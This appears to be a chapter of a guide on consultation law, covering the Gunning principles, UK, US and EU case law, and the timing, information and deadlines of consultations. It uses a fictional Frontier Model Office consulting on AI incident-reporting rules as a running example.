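Consulting on one preferred option makes it easiest for people to say exactly what is wrong with a proposal, because officials can set out its text, cost and reasons. It is also more honest than offering a choice when the department has a strong preference, as the UK government had when it named a "preferred option" on the use of copyright works to train AI. But people may assume the result is fixed and not reply, and officials who have spent months on one design may become reluctant to abandon it.

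Courts allow a public body to consult on a preferred option as long as it would still abandon that option for good reason. The consultation is unlawful if the body has already decided. It may also be unlawful if the body hides that it had alternatives, as in *Moseley*, or if people reasonably think a policy is open to debate when the minister intends only to restate it, as in a 2019 case about fracking.

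### Late consultation in the United States

American agencies usually take comments on a proposed rule after developing it in detail. By then they have often chosen a legal theory, analysed the costs and written the text. Judges see this as a natural part of the process, and Congress may even require it. For example, Congress required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to state "with particularity" why it was proposing a rule.

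In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed restrictions on television advertising to children. Its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had argued in a speech the previous November that advertisers exploited children's inexperience and that sugary foods could harm them. Advertising associations and the cereal company Kellogg sued to have him removed from the proceeding. A district judge ordered his removal, but the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reversed the order in *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1980).

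The district judge had applied a test from a case about one company, a finishing school charged with false advertising. While that charge was pending before the FTC, an earlier chairman had publicly mocked advertisements that promised to turn charm-school pupils into airline hostesses. The test asks whether a disinterested observer could conclude that the official had to some extent prejudged the facts. The appeals court thought it unsuitable for general rules, which depend more on predictions and policy judgments than on who did what. It held that a challenger must make a "clear and convincing showing" that the official has "an unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome. Pertschuk had argued for a legal theory, but nothing showed that he was unable to change his mind.

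An agency head who says in a speech that frontier AI developers under-report dangerous incidents could therefore still vote on a reporting rule. The stricter test would apply if she accused a named developer of concealing an incident and then adjudicated a case involving that company.

The judges added that the best time for officials to discuss a problem with the public is before they make a proposal. In practice, people with access to the agency at that point may influence the rule more than those who comment later.

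The U.S. Supreme Court made it even harder to challenge an agency's attitude in *Little Sisters of the Poor* (2020). In 2017, federal departments exempted employers with religious or moral objections from a requirement to cover contraception. They did this through interim final rules, which take effect without a prior proposal. They then invited comments for 60 days, and in 2018 issued almost identical final rules. A lower court blocked these because the departments had lacked a "flexible and open-minded attitude". The Supreme Court declined to apply an open-mindedness test because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't contain one. It checked only whether the departments had followed the steps in the Act, and found that they had.

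The "unalterably closed mind" test probably still applies, because it rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process and concerns whether a particular official may take part. Few challengers are likely to meet it. An English claimant can at least ask a judge to infer from emails and drafts whether the consultation was genuine.

### Before and after the European Commission adopts a proposal

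The European Commission asks for views at several points. The first is the call for evidence, when respondents can still argue that no law is necessary. But they cannot comment on a threshold or definition that the Commission has not yet written, which is why the European Ombudsman wanted people to see the preferred options as well.

Feedback on an adopted proposal comes much later, once the commissioners have agreed a text and sent it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The Commission collects comments and passes them on to both. The law is still at a formative stage, since Parliament and the Council can rewrite it, but the Commission has already made its own choice. A respondent who wants a different article has to persuade legislators. For delegated acts, such as a change to the AI Act's computing threshold, the Commission normally publishes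 the draft for feedback before adopting it, so comments can still change its mind.

### A regulator chooses its moment

Suppose Parliament has given a fictional British regulator, the Frontier Model Office, the power to make rules on reporting AI incidents and required it to consult first. By June, its staff have drafted a rule that developers must report any serious incident within 72 hours. The board wants the rule in force by January. A supplier is offering to build the reporting website, and the chief executive is due to give a speech in September.

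In March the Office could usefully have asked open questions about which incidents developers already record, but that would not have met its duty to consult, because it had no proposal. In June it has a draft, and asking general questions while withholding the draft would waste everyone's time. If it waits until the board has approved the final rule, it will be consulting on a decision already made.

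July is the right time to consult. The board should approve the draft for consultation only, and its minutes should record that the deadline, the definition of a serious incident and the treatment of near misses are all open. In the consultation paper, the Office can state that it prefers 72 hours and briefly explain why it thinks 24 hours is too short and 15 days too long. Staff may prepare the legal text and a website design, but the Office should not yet sign a contract that makes sense only if the rule goes ahead. In her speech, the chief executive can say that she favours 72 hours and wants to hear objections, but she should not announce that 72-hour reporting starts in January.

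A developer might then reply that its engineers often cannot tell within three days whether the model or a faulty test caused an incident. The board could respond by requiring a short notice within 72 hours and a full report within 30 days. It could also keep the original rule if it had considered the point and had a reason to.

A US agency with the same draft would run little risk from the speech, and a court would not strike down its final rule merely for matching the proposal. The European Commission could publish a draft delegated act and still change it. If it needed new legislation, it should show people its preferred deadline before adopting the proposal, because afterwards developers would have to take any good objection to Parliament and the Council.

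## Giving people enough information to respond

The second Gunning principle requires a public body to give reasons and facts along with its proposal. Without them, a regulator can consult at a formative stage, with an open mind, and still receive useless replies. For example, if the fictional Frontier Model Office published its 72-hour reporting rule without explaining why it chose 72 hours, developers could object to the number but could not show where the reasoning went wrong.

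### What *Coughlan* requires

The best-known account of this duty comes from Pamela Coughlan's case against her health authority, decided in 1999 and reported in 2001. Coughlan, who had been severely disabled in a road accident, moved with seven other patients to Mardon House in Devon after health officials promised them a home for life. The authority later decided to close it. She won because the authority had broken that promise. The Court of Appeal criticised the authority's consultation but found no significant breach of the Gunning principles, as Legal Action Group notes.

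Lord Woolf held that a public body must give enough reasons for its proposal to allow "intelligent consideration and an intelligent response". Because consultation "is not litigation", the body need not publish every submission it receives or, unless a statute requires it, all the advice it has taken. But it must tell people clearly what it proposes and "exactly why it is under positive consideration", and he acknowledged that this could mean telling them a good deal.

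Later judges considered which facts people need. In 2008 Lord Justice Richards held that fairness does not always require a body to disclose significant information, although how significant it is matters a great deal. In 2010 Mr Justice Ouseley held that consultees must know either what will probably weigh heavily in the decision or the grounds on which the body expects to decide. According to 11KBW, the Court of Appeal added in the 2018 *Help Refugees* case that a consultation is unfair if the consultation paper is materially misleading or too confused for people to respond properly.

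Under this approach, the Frontier Model Office would not have to publish every email from a laboratory. But if its board had chosen 72 hours because of a study of past incidents, it would probably have to tell people about the study and what it found.

### The options Haringey left out

Until April 2013, a national benefit covered some or all of the council tax, the local tax on homes, for poorer households in England. The government then abolished the benefit, told each council to design its own scheme, and cut the funding to about 90% of the previous cost. Each council had to publish a draft scheme and consult people likely to have an interest in it. In the UK Supreme Court case *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), Lord Wilson examined how one London council had done this.

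About 36,000 Haringey households, a third of the borough, received the benefit, and 25,560 of them paid no council tax. Haringey expected a shortfall of 17% to 18% because claimant numbers were rising, and the law required it to protect pensioners. In July 2012 Mr Ellicott, its head of revenues and benefits, decided against absorbing the loss because it would mean cutting services. He recommended that claimants other than pensioners lose 18% to 22% of their support, and the council's cabinet agreed.

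Haringey then delivered a letter, a booklet and a questionnaire to all 36,000 households. Ellicott explained in the letter that the shortfall could reach £5.7 million. He added in bold type that this meant "the introduction of a local Council Tax Reduction Scheme" would directly affect the help given to people below pension age. Haringey could instead have raised council tax, cut services or spent some of its £76.8 million in reserves, but it mentioned none of these options in the letter or the booklet. The questionnaire asked whether all working-age claimants should bear the reduction equally and whether some groups should keep their support at the expense of others. It did not ask whether support should be reduced at all.

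Paul Nicolson, a clergyman and anti-poverty campaigner, wrote to oppose the whole plan. Haringey replied that he had not made clear which group he wanted to protect or how the council should then make up the shortfall. Nicolson pointed out that other councils were absorbing the cut and added, "There is no consultation taking place about that central issue." Haringey changed its scheme after the consultation to exempt disabled people, but other working-age claimants lost 19.8% of their support.

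The High Court and the Court of Appeal rejected the residents' challenge because they thought the other options would have been reasonably obvious. Two of the three appeal judges also reasoned that the statute required consultation only on the draft scheme. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

Lord Wilson accepted that Haringey was consulting on its preferred scheme, but held that this inevitably meant inviting views on possible alternatives. The council was mainly consulting its poorest residents, who faced real hardship while richer residents would contribute nothing to the shortfall. Fairness therefore required it to refer briefly to the other ways of absorbing the loss and its reasons for rejecting them. Even if residents could guess the options, they could not guess the reasons, which Lord Wilson himself could not work out after reading the council's evidence. The papers also presented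 the cut as already decided, so a resident who had thought of raising council tax would have concluded that the idea was irrelevant.

Haringey could easily have given its residents better information. Birmingham, which also planned to reduce support, told its residents that keeping support at the old level would mean raising council tax by about 4.4%, cutting services, or both, and asked which they would choose. Across England, 58% of councils had absorbed some or all of the shortfall.

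The court did not expect Haringey to mention everything. During the consultation, the government offered councils a temporary grant if they limited the loss for the poorest households. Haringey decided not to take it and did not tell residents about it. Lord Wilson held that not telling them was lawful, because the grant added no substantially different option and less than five weeks of the consultation remained.

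### How Lord Wilson and Lord Reed differed

Lord Wilson based his decision on the common law duty to act fairly, which he thought governs how a body consults, whatever the source of its duty to consult. Lord Reed relied instead on the purpose of the statute. In his view Haringey had not been "unfair" in the usual legal sense, because it was making financial policy for the whole borough, not interfering with particular people's legally protected interests. Parliament had required consultation so that the public could take part in the decision, and ordinary residents could not do so meaningfully without an outline of the realistic alternatives and the council's main reasons for its choice.

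Lord Reed thought that a consultation does not always have to cover rejected options. He cited a case about the closure of a court, in which the judges had not thought this necessary. He also warned against long or complex documents. Lady Hale and Lord Clarke saw very little difference between the two approaches and agreed with both.

Lawyers were less sure. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014) asked whether Lady Hale and Lord Clarke had agreed with Lord Wilson only out of politeness, which would mean that three of the five judges favoured Lord Reed's approach. In the note *R (Moseley) v LB Haringey*, Broach (2014), a barrister who had represented the original claimant, was unsure how the ruling would apply to consultees with specialist knowledge, or where no statute required the consultation. The Court of Appeal had recently held, in a case about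 the London Metal Exchange, that a body generally need not provide information about options it is not proposing.

Both doubts matter for frontier AI because developers know the subject well and most British consultations on it will be voluntary. Lord Reed's reasoning offers little help where there is no statute to interpret, so a consultee would probably have to rely on Lord Wilson's. The organiser can avoid the argument by adding a paragraph on each serious option it rejected.

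### Nuclear power without the costs or the waste

Mr Justice Sullivan's 2007 ruling for Greenpeace concerned missing evidence as well as the government's broken promise of full consultation. The 2006 consultation paper contained nothing of substance on cost or radioactive waste, the two main obstacles to building new nuclear power stations. Thornton and Edwards explain in *Power hungry* that the judge thought it looked like an "issues paper", a document for gathering views on a subject, and that it contained no proposal as such. Almost all the important information emerged after the consultation had closed.

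The paper was also misleading about the position of the government's advisory committee on radioactive waste. The committee published its draft report two weeks after the consultation deadline, according to *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007), a note from Monckton Chambers, the chambers of one of Greenpeace's barristers. Sullivan asked how it could be fair to tell people that a committee was studying a major obstacle and then decide without inviting comments on its conclusions.

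As a result, someone who thought nuclear power too expensive could say so but could not challenge the government's figures. *Government's key energy review declared 'legally flawed'* reports that the Sustainable Development Commission, which advised the government, had complained in its own response that people had to comment without knowing the reactor design, the cost or the plans for waste.

Sullivan said that almost any consultation could have been improved with hindsight, and that a court should intervene only if something has gone "clearly and radically wrong". Broach points out that the Supreme Court did not repeat this demanding test in *Moseley*.

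Public bodies may also commission reports while a consultation is running, and they can usually keep their internal work private unless it contains new material that could be significant to the decision. In *Edwards* (2006), the Environment Agency had relied on specialised reports that contained new material about air emissions, and outsiders could not comment on them because they did not know the reports existed. Thornton and Edwards contrast the nuclear paper with the government's consultation on airports a few years earlier, which a judge said provided a "truly immense" amount of information.

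### The £33 million estimate that solicitors never saw

In England and Wales, solicitors who defend people in the Crown Court on legal aid usually receive a fee calculated partly from the number of pages of prosecution evidence, up to a cap. In February 2017 the Ministry of Justice proposed to lower the cap from 10,000 pages to 6,000. It blamed a 2014 ruling, *Napper*, for allowing more electronic evidence, such as phone records, to count towards the total, and wanted to return payments for such pages to their earlier level.

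The ministry told consultees that total spending under the scheme had risen by £49 million in two years and that the lower cap would save between £26 million and £36 million a year. It did not tell them how much of the rise it attributed to *Napper*. Officials had an estimate of £33 million from a Legal Aid Agency analysis, and had set the new cap at 6,000 pages because that would save about the same amount. They gave the estimate to ministers but left it out of the consultation papers. The ministry asked consultees whether they agreed with the 6,000-page limit and, if not, what limit they would prefer.

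In the High Court's *The Law Society v The Lord Chancellor* (2018), Lord Justice Leggatt and Mrs Justice Carr found it impossible to see how anyone could answer those questions intelligently without the estimate. They considered four factors:

- what the ministry was proposing and how seriously it could affect people
- how far the case for the proposal rested on the missing information
- whether the body had a good reason for withholding the information
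- whether withholding it had harmed the consultees' ability to respond.

All four counted against the ministry. The fee for one type of trial could fall by 37%. The estimate was "pivotal" to the decision, and officials gave no reason for leaving it out of the consultation. The Law Society's expert, the economist Abigail Adams, found two serious flaws in the analysis, which consultees could have raised if they had seen it. An official also told the court that the agency had compared the wrong years by mistake. The agency had assumed that any rise in the average cost of a case came from extra pages of evidence, and that *Napper* had caused the extra pages. A solicitor could have tested both assumptions against her own files.

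The ministry argued that solicitors were sophisticated enough to infer from the projected savings that an estimate existed, and could have emailed an official to ask for it. One solicitors' association had in fact written that *Napper* had cost £30 million. The judges had difficulty expressing their view of this argument "in language of appropriate moderation". If a ministry bases its proposal on an analysis of the crucial question, consultees are entitled to expect it to mention that analysis. The solicitors' expertise was a reason to disclose the analysis, because they were the people most able to find its mistakes.

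This narrows Lord Wilson's point in *Moseley* that a public body may be less specific with expert consultees than with the general public. Officials can leave out background that experts already know, but they cannot expect experts to guess at unpublished work. A frontier AI developer does not need an explanation of how companies test models for dangerous capabilities. But if a regulator chose a threshold because of particular test results, the developer needs to know about those results, even if secrecy limits how much the regulator can publish.

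### American agencies and their data

US agencies must also disclose the main studies and data behind a proposed rule. Judges created this duty, as section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act does not mention data.

The leading case is *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The Environmental Protection Agency had limited the dust that new cement plants could emit, relying partly on tests at existing plants. It released the details of its test methods only after it had made the rule, and manufacturers then criticised them. The federal appeals court in Washington sent the matter back to the EPA, ruling that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, is "known only to the agency".

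The same court applied the doctrine in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008). The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the airwaves, had made rules for companies that deliver internet access over power lines, and amateur radio operators feared interference. The commission relied on studies by its own staff but published them only after making the rules, with parts blacked out that it said it had not relied on. The court held that an agency cannot rely on the helpful parts of a study and hide the rest, and it ordered the commission to release the full studies and take comments on them. A challenger must also show that it would have had something useful to say, much as the Law Society had to show that the missing analysis mattered.

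Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a U.S. Supreme Court justice, wrote separately in the radio case that the doctrine stood on "a shaky legal foundation". He found no duty to disclose studies in the statute's short list of what an agency's notice must contain. He also thought the doctrine hard to reconcile with *Vermont Yankee*, the 1978 decision that generally stops courts from adding to the procedures the statute requires. In addition, Congress expressly required the Environmental Protection Agency to summarise its data when it proposes many kinds of air pollution rule, which suggests that the general statute does not already require it.

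Supporters of the *Portland Cement* doctrine can answer that section 553 entitles people to participate through comments, and that comments are worth little if the evidence is hidden. Courts also have to judge whether the evidence supports the final rule, which is difficult if nobody outside the agency has been able to criticise it. These are good reasons to publish the data, but Kavanaugh has the stronger argument about the statute's wording. An agency writing a frontier AI rule should follow *Portland Cement* anyway, because a lower court is likely to enforce it and because outside engineers may find errors that the agency's staff missed.

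### What the European Commission publishes

The Commission's Better Regulation rules require consultation documents to be clear and concise and to include all the information people need to respond. Under the minimum standards that the Commission adopted in 2002, on which its later guidelines build, that information includes:

- the context, scope and aims of the consultation
- the specific issues open for discussion
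- the deadline, contact details and any planned hearings
- how the Commission will handle the responses, and what happens next
- references to related documents.

When the Commission plans an impact assessment, which compares the options and their effects, its call for evidence should also outline the problem, the objectives, the possible options and their likely impacts. As written, this goes further than section 553, which does not require an agency to list the options it has rejected.

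The Commission publishes the finished impact assessment only when it adopts its proposal, so respondents to the main consultation see a sketch of the options without the full analysis. The reasoning in the Law Society case would probably count against a British ministry that withheld a decisive analysis until after its decision.

### A checklist for the organiser

An organiser can often spot missing information from the replies. The table uses the Frontier Model Office's 72-hour rule as its example.

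| Item | What the Office could publish | How its absence shows in the responses |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Which serious incidents developers failed to report, and what harm followed | Some people deny that there is a problem, and others propose solutions to a different one |
| Options, including rejected ones | 24 hours, 15 days and voluntary reporting, with a short reason for rejecting each | People ask why the Office did not consider an option that it has in fact rejected, or discuss only the details of the 72-hour rule |
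| Evidence | The incident records behind the choice of 72 hours, or a summary of any it cannot release | People call the number arbitrary, or offer anecdotes because they have no data to criticise |
| Assumptions | That engineers can usually recognise a serious incident within three days, and how long a report takes to write | Similar companies give very different estimates of the cost because each has guessed at the workload |
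| Uncertainties | That nobody knows how many near misses occur, or whether small developers record them | People treat a rough estimate as a fact, and nobody offers the missing figures |
| Likely effects on each group | The costs for large and small developers, and what hospitals, cloud providers and the public would gain or lose | Nearly all the replies come from large developers, and other people write that they cannot tell whether the rule affects them |

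The Office should also state which parts of the proposal can still change. The Sustainable Development Commission recommended this for the second nuclear consultation, according to Greenpeace UK's *Nuclear consultation* (2007).

Staff should start reading responses while the consultation is still open, so that they can correct any gap in the published information. In the legal aid case, a solicitor named Meyer, who had worked closely with the ministry on the design of the fee scheme, wrote that the proposal's assumptions were "not supported by any empirical evidence or data". The officials who read his response knew about the £33 million analysis and did not tell him. They could have published the analysis and allowed more time for comments.

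A consultation paper may give people too little information even if few of them complain. Haringey council received 1,287 responses. According to the Supreme Court, at least ten suggested cutting services and at least 11 suggested raising council tax. The council's lawyers could cite these replies as a sign that residents knew the alternatives, but Lord Wilson thought such a tiny number arguably suggested the opposite. Before publishing, an organiser can ask a few people from each affected group to read the draft paper and explain what else the public body could do. If they cannot name a realistic alternative, the paper needs to describe one.

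## Allowing enough time and asking the right people

A well-written consultation paper is of little use to people who hear about it late or have no time to answer. The third Gunning principle requires adequate time to respond, but English judges have never fixed a minimum number of weeks. In a case reported in 1986, Mr Justice Webster held that the time need not be ample but must be "at least enough to enable the relevant purpose to be fulfilled". The time needed depends on whom the organiser is consulting.

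### Eight weeks on disability benefits

Mr Justice Calver (2025), in *Clifford v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, ruled against the government partly because its consultation was too short. The case concerned the Work Capability Assessment, which officials use to decide which benefit claimants are too ill or disabled to work. Claimants in the most seriously affected group received an extra £390 a month and did not have to prepare for work. The department proposed tightening the tests for that group on 5 September 2023 and closed the consultation on 30 October, just under eight weeks later.

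The papers were misleading. Officials presented the changes as a way to give people support that the existing rules denied them. Claimants could already choose that support, and the proposals would make it compulsory and reduce or remove benefit for those who refused. The main text did not expressly mention that people moved out of the group would lose the £390. In an Easy Read version, written for readers including people with learning disabilities, officials said that the government would not force people to work or "take away money if they do not". They also left out that saving money was one of the main reasons for the changes. On the department's later figures, 424,000 people a year would receive less, while only 15,000 extra people would find work.

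Ministers were in a hurry because they wanted to count the savings in the Autumn Statement, the chancellor's budget announcement on 22 November. The changes would not start before 2025. Officials had recommended waiting until spring, and in July they warned by email that an autumn announcement would not comply with the Gunning principles. The chair of the Commons Work and Pensions Committee asked the department to consider extending the deadline, but the department did not extend it.

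The government's barrister argued that only a "tiny minority" of respondents had complained about the time allowed. Calver replied that the percentage who complained could not settle the question. He relied instead on the difficulties organisations had faced in responding. Inclusion Scotland had tried to arrange an event for its members at short notice but could not hold it. Disability groups were also dealing with another government consultation, which overlapped with this one for a month. And because the papers were so unclear, people needed "more time, not less" to work out how the changes would affect them.

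Calver added that the lack of time would have made the consultation unlawful even if the papers had been adequate. But the case concerned major proposals that surprised vulnerable people who stood to lose income, so the ruling does not mean that eight weeks is always too short. A laboratory with its own policy team would struggle to use the ruling to challenge an eight-week consultation on testing methods. A patients' group might do better, because a claimant only has to show unfairness to one group of consultees.

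### Standard periods in the three systems

Until 2012, UK departments followed a code of practice that normally called for consultations of at least 12 weeks. A footnote to the government's *Consultation principles* records that it also agreed in 2010 to consult voluntary organisations for 12 weeks where appropriate, and to explain any shorter period. The current principles set no minimum. Ministers told Parliament that departments should judge the length case by case, according to Parallel Parliament. Many charities still expect 12 weeks, and Disability Wales complained that the benefits consultation was shorter than that.

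The US Administrative Procedure Act does not set a minimum comment period either. The 30 days in the Act are the time between publishing a final rule and enforcing it, although agencies conventionally treat 30 days as the minimum for comments too. Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 called for at least 60 days in most cases, and Barack Obama's Executive Order 13563, published in the Federal Register (2011), repeated that figure. Neither recommendation gives commenters a right they can enforce in court. Clinton's order was still in use in February 2025, when Donald Trump built on it in an order on White House review of regulations, published in the Federal Register (2025).

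Judges will still reject a period too short for people to comment meaningfully. *North Carolina Growers' Association v. UFW* (Keenan and Wilkinson, 2012), a federal appeals court case, concerned rules on temporary foreign farm workers that the Department of Labor had issued in December 2008. In March 2009, under a new labor secretary, the department proposed to suspend them for nine months and bring back the 1987 rules. It allowed ten days for comments and refused to consider any on the merits of either set of rules.

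The court overturned the suspension, mainly because of the ban on discussing the merits. It treated the "exceedingly short" period as further evidence that people had no meaningful opportunity to comment. The judges held that ten days would rarely be enough unless the agency had to act within days. Other courts had accepted 15 days when Congress had demanded speed, and seven days when a dispute over landing slots threatened flights across the country.

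The farm workers who defended the suspension pointed out that the department had received 800 comments. The judges compared this with the 11,000 comments it had received in 60 days on the 2008 rules. The daily rate was also lower, at about 80 comments compared with 183, though the ban on discussing the merits may have put some people off.

US agencies sometimes issue rules without any comment period. According to a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, they did not use notice and comment for about 31% of the final rules they issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 (cited in Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026, *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*).

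Under its Better Regulation rules, the European Commission has normally allowed 12 weeks for a public consultation and four weeks for a call for evidence or for feedback on a draft delegated act. The April 2026 plan to revise those rules may change both periods. *Speed Over Substance* (Saravakos, 2026) criticises the plan as a misdiagnosis of EU lawmaking. The Commission's earlier call for evidence on the reform lasted four weeks, from 7 January to 4 February, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches consultation on how to make EU legislation easier* (2026). The Commission counted 288 submissions from 27 countries. Anyone planning an EU consultation should check the current guidelines for both periods.

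### What lengthens or shortens a fair period

The number of pages is only a rough guide to how long people need. The benefits consultation covered five changes with several options for each, and even experts found the consequences hard to follow. Emma Cotton, of the performers' union Equity, has a law degree and nearly 20 years' experience of social security advice. She told the court that she understood the legal effects only because she was a specialist. Organisers can reduce the time people need by writing more clearly.

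An individual can answer a consultation in an evening, but an organisation that speaks for its members has to tell them about the proposal, hold a meeting, write a draft and get it approved, and most of these steps cannot overlap. In the benefits consultation, the department had received 435 responses by the fourth week and 1,348 by the end, so about two-thirds arrived in the second half. Some of those later responses might still have arrived if the consultation had lasted only four weeks, because people often reply close to a deadline, but organisations that could not meet their members in time would have been unable to respond.

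The Cabinet Office tells departments that charities may need longer to respond than businesses. If a consultation runs over a holiday, the department should extend the deadline or talk to the main interested groups beforehand. It should generally not launch a consultation during a national or local election campaign.

A recent consultation on the same subject can justify a shorter or narrower one. Milton Keynes and two other councils challenged the government for changing the planning rules for shared houses after asking only a few "key partners", including the Local Government Association. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge because the government had consulted councils fully in 2009 and already knew their objections. A regulator that consulted on a draft evaluation rule in spring could therefore reasonably allow a few weeks for comments on a revised definition in autumn. It would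 need to allow longer if the revision covered developers the first draft had not.

The reason for the deadline also matters. An emergency can justify a shorter period, but the department in *Clifford* set its deadline only because it wanted to announce savings on a particular day.

### Asking only one side

Consulting a one-sided group can be as unfair as setting a short deadline, but UK courts will intervene only if the government was holding a consultation in the legal sense. The civil liberties group Liberty faced this limit when it challenged regulations on protests.

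Under the Public Order Act 1986, the police can impose conditions on a protest that may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community". In December 2022, after climate protesters had blocked major roads, the prime minister invited police leaders to Downing Street and asked what they needed, and they requested a definition of serious disruption. Officials sent them draft clauses with eight questions, and the police replied six days later. The government did not consult any group that represented protesters. The House of Lords rejected the clauses, but ministers made similar changes by regulations in June 2023, extending the police powers to disruption that was "more than minor".

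In May 2024 the High Court held that the government had chosen to consult and had done so unfairly. It noted that the changes exposed protesters to criminal penalties and that asking their representatives would not have been onerous. The Court of Appeal disagreed on this point in May 2025. In *The National Council for Civil Liberties v The Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Lord Justice Underhill (2025) held that the government's exchange with the police was not a formal consultation. The High Court had applied the conditions from *Eveleigh*, such as a specific proposal at a formative stage. Underhill held that a discussion can meet those conditions without being a consultation, and that a court must look more broadly at the purpose and character of the exercise. Here officials were seeking practical advice from the police, who are part of the state, and were not inviting arguments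 for and against.

The Home Office had written in a draft memorandum that it had "consulted" the police but, as in *Eveleigh*, the label did not matter. Officials added "targeted engagement" to the final version, and Underhill inferred that they had noticed the legal risk. Liberty still won the case because the minister had no power to lower the threshold in this way.

Private companies do not belong to the state, so ministers who discussed a frontier AI rule only with developers could not rely on that part of Underhill's reasoning. They could rely on an earlier case that he approved, in which the government had talked to insurers about cutting the legal costs recoverable in injury claims, but not to the solicitors who would lose money. Lord Justice Elias held that this was lawful, because contact with interest groups is "the very warp and woof of democratic government" and voters can punish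 ministers who listen to only one side. That reasoning is weaker when the talks are private, because voters who don't know about them can't punish ministers for them.

Once a government begins a formal consultation, it must choose fairly whom to consult, though it has broad discretion. Underhill saw no reason to exempt voluntary consultations. The Court of Appeal's earlier ruling against a selective consultation during the pandemic rested partly on the education secretary's statutory duty to consult "any persons he considers appropriate" before changing the rules on children's social care. He consulted care providers but not the Children's Commissioner or any organisation representing children in care, which the judges held to be irrational. If Parliament passed a frontier AI law with the same clause, a minister who consulted only the AI laboratories would be vulnerable to a similar claim.

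### Open calls and targeted invitations

An open call lets anyone respond, including people the organiser would not have thought to invite. But large companies employ staff to watch for such calls, so they may send most of the detailed replies. A targeted invitation can reach a hospital or a small research group that would otherwise have missed the consultation, but the organiser picks the respondents and may pick those it already knows.

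This choice is part of the argument over the EU reform. The environmental law group ClientEarth argued in its *Reply to the call for evidence on Better Regulation* (2026) that public consultation must remain the default. In June, civil society organisations told the Commission that its plans would create "a hierarchy of stakeholders" favouring companies (epicenter.works, *A slide away from better regulation, not progress towards it*, 2026). The Good Lobby reports that the Commission maintains targeted methods complement public consultation, but doubts that they do. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2026) warns that consultations required by the EU treaties could become a matter of administrative choice.

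A consultation works best when the organiser publishes the proposal for everyone and also invites the groups least likely to see it to respond. The organiser should record whom it invited and why, and publish notes of its meetings with companies so that others can answer the companies' arguments.

### A timetable for a 60-page proposal

Suppose the fictional Frontier Model Office is consulting laboratories, academics and the public on a 60-page proposal for how developers must evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. A laboratory might need about five weeks, mostly for its engineers and lawyers to agree on a text. A learned society whose committee meets monthly might need nine. A patients' charity might spend two weeks reading the paper, three arranging meetings, two holding them, two drafting a reply and two getting its trustees' approval. That makes 11 weeks, or 12 with a spare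 week.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 July 2027 | Announce the opening date and the subjects, so that societies and charities can reserve time |
| 13 September | Publish the proposal with a four-page plain-language summary, and mark which questions are for specialists |
| 20–24 September | Hold a technical briefing, open to academics as well as laboratories, and publish a recording |
| 11 October | Receive early estimates from the laboratories of what the tests would cost |
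| 18 October | Publish those estimates, without commercial secrets, and correct any mistakes in the paper |
| 25 October – 12 November | Hold public meetings with charities and pay their costs |
| 15 November | Check which groups have not replied, contact them, and decide whether to extend the deadline |
| 6 December | Close the consultation |
| 28 February 2028 | Publish the response, 12 weeks after closing, as the Cabinet Office principles recommend |

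This schedule avoids August and Christmas and gives everyone else seven weeks to question the laboratories' cost estimates. If the Office finds a serious error in November, it should extend the deadline to mid-January, because a two-week extension to 20 December would fall in the busiest weeks before the holiday.

If a US agency opened its consultation on the same day and allowed 60 days for comments, the comment period would end on 12 November, as the public meetings finished. With 30 days, it would end on 13 October, before anyone outside the laboratories had seen the estimates.

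## Weighing the responses and revising the proposal

The Frontier Model Office plans to close its consultation on evaluating models on 6 December 2027 and publish its reply 12 weeks later. In between, the fourth Gunning principle requires the Office to take the responses conscientiously into account before it decides. As 11KBW notes, judges tie this duty closely to the first principle, because a decision-maker with a closed mind breaches both.

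### When most people object

If 90% of respondents oppose the evaluation rule, the board may still adopt it, because a consultation is not a vote. People also choose whether to respond, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

The board needs to know why people object. If most opponents dislike any regulation of AI, the board can answer them in a paragraph, because Parliament settled whether to regulate when it created the Office. If engineers explain that the tests would miss the capabilities that worry the Office, the board should reconsider the tests, even if only five engineers wrote in.

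A lopsided result can still be useful. It is a warning about compliance when the objectors are the people who would have to carry out the rule, and it may also mean that the consultation paper was unclear. Officials should give the board the figure, broken down by type of respondent. The published reply should admit that most respondents were opposed and explain why the Office is going ahead.

### The fracking evidence that never reached the minister

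In 2015 the British government told Parliament that shale gas could serve as a bridge while the country built up low-carbon energy. It relied on a 2013 study by David MacKay and Timothy Stone to show that using shale gas this way was consistent with its climate targets. Friends of the Earth challenged the policy on climate grounds at a 2016 inquiry into fracking sites in Lancashire. The planning inspector replied that such arguments were a matter for future national policy, and the minister agreed.

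In February 2017 the campaign group Talk Fracking published a report by Paul Mobbs. He argued that newer measurements, some taken from aircraft, showed that the leak data MacKay and Stone had used were much too low. In March 2018 the housing department consulted on a new National Planning Policy Framework. The draft told local authorities to recognise the benefits of onshore oil and gas, including fracking. In Question 37, the department asked for comments on the changes to the minerals chapter and on "any other aspects of the text". Talk Fracking submitted its evidence to the consultation.

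An official who copied the group's response into a survey tool left out the footnote that linked to the Mobbs report. The department's shale specialists thought the report had little relevance to a high-level policy and said they could not assess the science. Ministers received a summary of 569 comments on the oil, gas and coal section. It described minimal support and objections on environmental and climate grounds, but did not mention the new evidence. The policy went into the final framework that July.

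Claire Stephenson, a supporter of the group, went to court. The government's barrister argued that the department had only copied an existing policy into a new document, so the merits of fracking were never in question. In *Stephenson v Secretary of State for Housing and Communities and Local Government*, Dove (2019) rejected this argument because nothing in the published papers would have suggested to a reasonable member of the public that the merits were excluded. Stephenson's barrister accepted that the department could lawfully have excluded them if it had said so. Because it had not, it had to consider the evidence it had invited. The judge found breaches of the first and fourth principles. He also held that the minister had ignored an obviously relevant consideration, since the minister could not advertise one decision and then take a narrower one.

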